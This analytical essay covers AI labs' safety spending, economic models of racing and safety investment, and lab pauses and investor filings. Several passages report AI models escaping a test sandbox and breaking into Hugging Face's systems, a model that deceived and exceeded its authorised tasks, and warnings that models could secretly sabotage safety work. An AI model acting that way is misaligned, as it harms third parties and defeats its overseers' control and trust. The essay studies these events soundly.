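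The share of computing power a lab gives to safety is an incomplete measure of its safety effort. As Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model does, so a lab could employ many safety researchers and still report a small share. Staff figures are just as hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company who focused on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That count leaves out people who worked on everyday product safety.

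Outside checks may not settle these questions soon. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Competition therefore limits what a lab will show the public, even when it has invited the public to judge it.

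### OpenAI's earlier promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to research alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than new products. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never provided the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

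Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly. If a lab's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 is about 0.7% of what it has in mid-2026.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | One week in July 2026 | Safety work | Computing power for AI R&D |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Since August 2026 | Monitoring | Computing cost of the work it covers |
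| OpenAI, 20% (promised) | Four years from July 2023 | Alignment research | Computing power secured by July 2023 |

Leike's account suggests that customer demand was a large part of the problem. ChatGPT had become popular faster than almost anyone expected, and the chips that served its users could also have been used for safety research. OpenAI may also have valued a lead over its rivals more than the promise, but demand for ChatGPT is enough to explain what happened.

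### How much would be enough

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that at least a third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, although it is a share of computing power rather than money.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from how much people would pay to avoid dying. Economists value preventing one death in the United States at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger falls within the next ten years, Americans should be willing to pay about $10,000 each per year, or roughly 11% of GDP, to remove all of it. If the money removed only a tenth of the danger, they should be willing to pay only about 1% of GDP.

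Jones's full model allows for doubt about how well the spending would work. It can still justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even for people who place no value on future generations. Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. At the rate estimated above, Anthropic spends about $800 million a year on computing for safety, nearly 400 times less. Even with its researchers' pay and safety spending by other labs, universities and governments added, the total is probably still far below $300 billion. A fair comparison would also count economic losses from going slowly, since lost economic activity made up most of the 4% in the Covid example. By that accounting, a lab that delays a useful model is spending on safety even if its research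 budget stays the same.

Delay may cost labs more than testing itself. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, estimated that safety tests like those of METR and Apollo Research would cost about $25 million for a model that cost at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI labs suggested the true figure was closer to 1%, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says labs recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasted six months, a four-week delay would use up about 15% of it.

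### Taking computing power from customers

In the allocation model, Gan considers where a lab should find more computing power for safety research. The model uses the same 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe as Gan's racing model. The lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator then moves some of the customers' share to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Capability research stays at 50%, so every new model arrives on its original date.

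Half of what safety researchers learn in the model needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab can learn from the models its customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

If customers give up the same share throughout, safety research can rise to 14.8%. Nearly tripling the computing power speeds up learning by only 36%, but that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

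Better timing lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%. In that plan, the lab starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and reduces the share in steps, returning to 5% halfway through the development of new capabilities. Early safety research makes every later model safer. Customers also lose less when the research is done early, because the lab has fewer computers and weaker models then. If the original chance of catastrophe is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

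Gan describes these numbers as the consequences of one set of judgments about risk, not as estimates of the real danger. The allocation model also has only one lab, and a regulator controls how that lab divides its computing power. In Gan's racing model, labs speed up when they have to do more safety research. The allocation model also leaves out the sales a lab would lose to rivals if it voluntarily moved computing power from customers to safety.

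Gan finds that a lab should take the extra computing power from capability research rather than from customers if that research uses more than about 64% of the total, because slowing it slightly then causes little delay. OpenAI put about three-quarters of its 2024 computing budget into R&D and about half of its 2025 budget, so the better source for OpenAI may have changed from research to customers within a year. Anthropic's 73% in 2026 suggests that it should cut capability research, but Gan warns that this figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

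The model gives less reliable guidance on research that makes AI both safer and more capable. A regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research will be can still choose nearly the best fixed plan. But in Gan's tests, if it doesn't know whether safety research also speeds up new capabilities, its plan can leave the chance of catastrophe about 6 percentage points higher than necessary. The unclear line between safety and capabilities research also makes the labs' published figures hard to compare.

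### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also encourage safety if customers suffer when an AI system fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that sells the same AI model to several competing companies. For example, a travel agency might use it in a chatbot that answers travellers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the lab can pay for extra safety training.

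With two agencies, each one's profit in the model is M × q², where M is the size of the market and q is the agency's sales to each customer:

q = (2 − γ − 2 × own cost + γ × rival's cost) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

The cost includes the expected cost of accidents, and γ measures how similar the two agencies' services are, from 0 to 1. If M is 1,000, γ is 0.8 and both agencies have a cost of 0.5, each earns a profit of 31.9. If one agency then lowers its cost to 0.45 by training its chatbot to be safer, its profit rises by 11.5 and its rival's falls by 4.1. The agency will therefore pay up to 11.5 for the training, although the two agencies together gain only 7.4.

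If the training costs 9, the rival will want it too. Each agency then earns 38.6 before paying for the training and 29.6 afterwards, which is less than at the start. Competition thus leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, and their customers benefit.

Tsoy finds that the lab, by contrast, may invest too little in safety even for the industry's own good, because it can collect only part of the gain through higher fees. Suppose spending 15 to make its model safer for everyone would raise the agencies' profits by 20. If the lab gets half of that gain, it earns 10, which is less than the 15 it would spend, so it doesn't invest. Minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the lab out of the market.

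Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, which covers small accidents whose costs fall on the companies that use AI. Competition rewards a lab for preventing failures that its customers notice and pay for, but gives it no similar reward for preventing harm to people who aren't customers. More competition could therefore improve everyday reliability while making labs hurry toward more dangerous systems.

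### Promises that depend on rivals

The labs' decisions have several possible explanations. A lab that expects a short lead to decide everything would likely be reluctant to pause alone over a danger that everyone faces. A lab that cares mainly about sales would likely fix whatever worries its customers. A lab that responds mainly to accidents would likely make changes soon after they happen.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that pausing wouldn't help anyone if other labs kept going. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

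Kaplan's argument closely matches Tan's model, in which holding back makes a lab no safer because its rival will deploy anyway. An executive who expected steady growth, rather than either huge profits or commercial failure, could make the same argument as long as rivals were close and the danger was shared. Customer demand is also a plausible explanation, since a pause would have sent much of Anthropic's fast-growing business to competitors. Politics also mattered, because Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage governments to adopt similar rules for every lab, and few had.

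Another decision that month is harder to explain by sales. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Rivals could sell to the Pentagon instead, just as they could keep training during a pause, so the refusal suggests that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a loss to avoid doing something they think is wrong. But losing government contracts hurt Anthropic much less than falling behind at the frontier would have. Together, the two decisions suggest that the leaders' values affect what Anthropic does, and that the race limits how much they will give up for those values.

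Anthropic still supports pauses in principle. In a 2026 report that The Decoder covered, it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that while Amodei was calling for slower progress, METR was finding that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This looks like hypocrisy, though a lab would also act this way if it sincerely preferred a joint slowdown to racing and preferred racing to stopping alone.

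OpenAI was more open about making its safeguards depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most capable models, saying it may lower its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the rival's system was dangerous and conclude that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more careful than the rival.

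The clause makes some sense for misuse, because blocking dangerous help in one model prevents less harm if criminals can already get the same help from another. It makes less sense for a system that might escape its developer's control, because a second such system adds a new danger. Customer demand seems to explain the clause better than an all-or-nothing view of AI does. Safeguards against dangerous requests also block some harmless ones, which can send users to a less restrictive rival even in a market with room for many labs. The clause describes only what OpenAI might do, so it is weaker evidence than an actual decision to lower safeguards would be.

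### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains AI through trial and error, on the newest models it planned to release. During the two-week pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller ones to test its safeguards.

Constantin describes two events that led to this. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" cyber risk, the highest level in its framework. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

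The timing strongly suggests that OpenAI was responding to these events, since it had the same rivals and the same hopes for AI in June and didn't pause then. Tan's model helps explain why this danger had more effect than the more distant danger of human extinction. In its equations, a lab waits when it faces a private loss, because a shared disaster cancels out. A lab that breaks into another company's systems faces lawsuits, angry customers and possibly regulators, and it bears much of that loss itself.

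A two-week delay set OpenAI back little in any case. In Gan's baseline contest between three evenly matched labs, a delay of that length lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 32.6%. A lab could firmly believe the race was all-or-nothing and still accept that reduction to prevent another breach. Holding back the largest training run was probably a bigger sacrifice, though its size depends on how long the hold lasted and what OpenAI did with the chips. Anthropic said at the time it saw no need to slow down. Less than a month later, Amodei called for the whole industry to do so.

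The following month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report of 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

Those faults would also have bothered paying customers, since a company that lets an AI agent manage its files or spend its money doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions and lies about it. In Tsoy's model, a lab fixes problems like these if it can recover enough of the benefit through its fees, so the decision doesn't show how OpenAI would treat an AI model that pleased its customers but endangered everyone else. Another failure would also have been more embarrassing after the recent breach.

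OpenAI was also in a good position to wait, because it already had a strong model on the market and Anthropic was having a difficult quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to weaker models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race predicts that a team with a lead will use some of it to be careful. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model. A lab that shelved its best model while behind its competitors would be a better test of how labs act under pressure.

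### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the form in which companies must describe their business and its risks before selling shares to the American public. In it, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could secretly undermine that work or weaken the training of their successors. Anthropic adds that its ability to measure how aligned its models are may decline as the models get better at hiding their objectives.

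Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures that any company has made before a share sale. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning extinction briefly and describing alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Few companies warn investors about the end of humanity, but the filing still gives a milder impression than Amodei's own estimate, which puts the probability of such a disaster at between 10% and 25%. Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so the filing is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks could happen than of what it expects.

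By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do so. It will welcome outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic's position is the clearest evidence that a lab believes a lead in AI research could decide the contest. In Gan's racing model, that belief is enough to make labs race dangerously fast. Anthropic has since delayed its next model by at least six weeks, though, so it will make some small sacrifices alone.

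Anthropic also says, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. The paper is a reply to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI progress. By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from less than 1% in February. If that share keeps rising, researchers will have to check more work in the same time, and a lab that believes its survival depends on speed will have a strong reason to check less of it.

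Lack of money doesn't explain how little computing power goes to safety. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed. It could easily pay for several times as much safety research if it had the people and ideas. Computing power may be harder to find, because Anthropic tells investors that demand has usually exceeded its supply. Anthropic also warns in the filing that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Because limited liability means investors can lose only what they invested, they have little financial reason to ask Anthropic to prevent damage beyond that amount.

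Investors may instead ask for speed. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need a steady supply of better models to justify the valuations at which they hope to sell shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. The duty is fairly weak in practice because only shareholders, not the people an accident might harm, can sue to enforce it.

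Anthropic's public positions on AI safety could also cost its shareholders money. The company warns that these positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, but it expects to keep taking them, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that cared only about its next contract would probably have stopped, although new safety rules could also help Anthropic by slowing its competitors.

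New shareholders will have little say in any of this because Anthropic's founders will keep control through a special class of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, helps choose the board, but Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees can together overrule it. The trust gains more power once enough founders have left. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly account of how the company is pursuing its mission, lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first goal.

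The founders can therefore refuse if investors demand faster releases or smaller safety budgets, but they can also race when everyone else would prefer caution. As long as they keep control, their beliefs about rivals and danger will affect Anthropic's safety spending more than investors' beliefs will.
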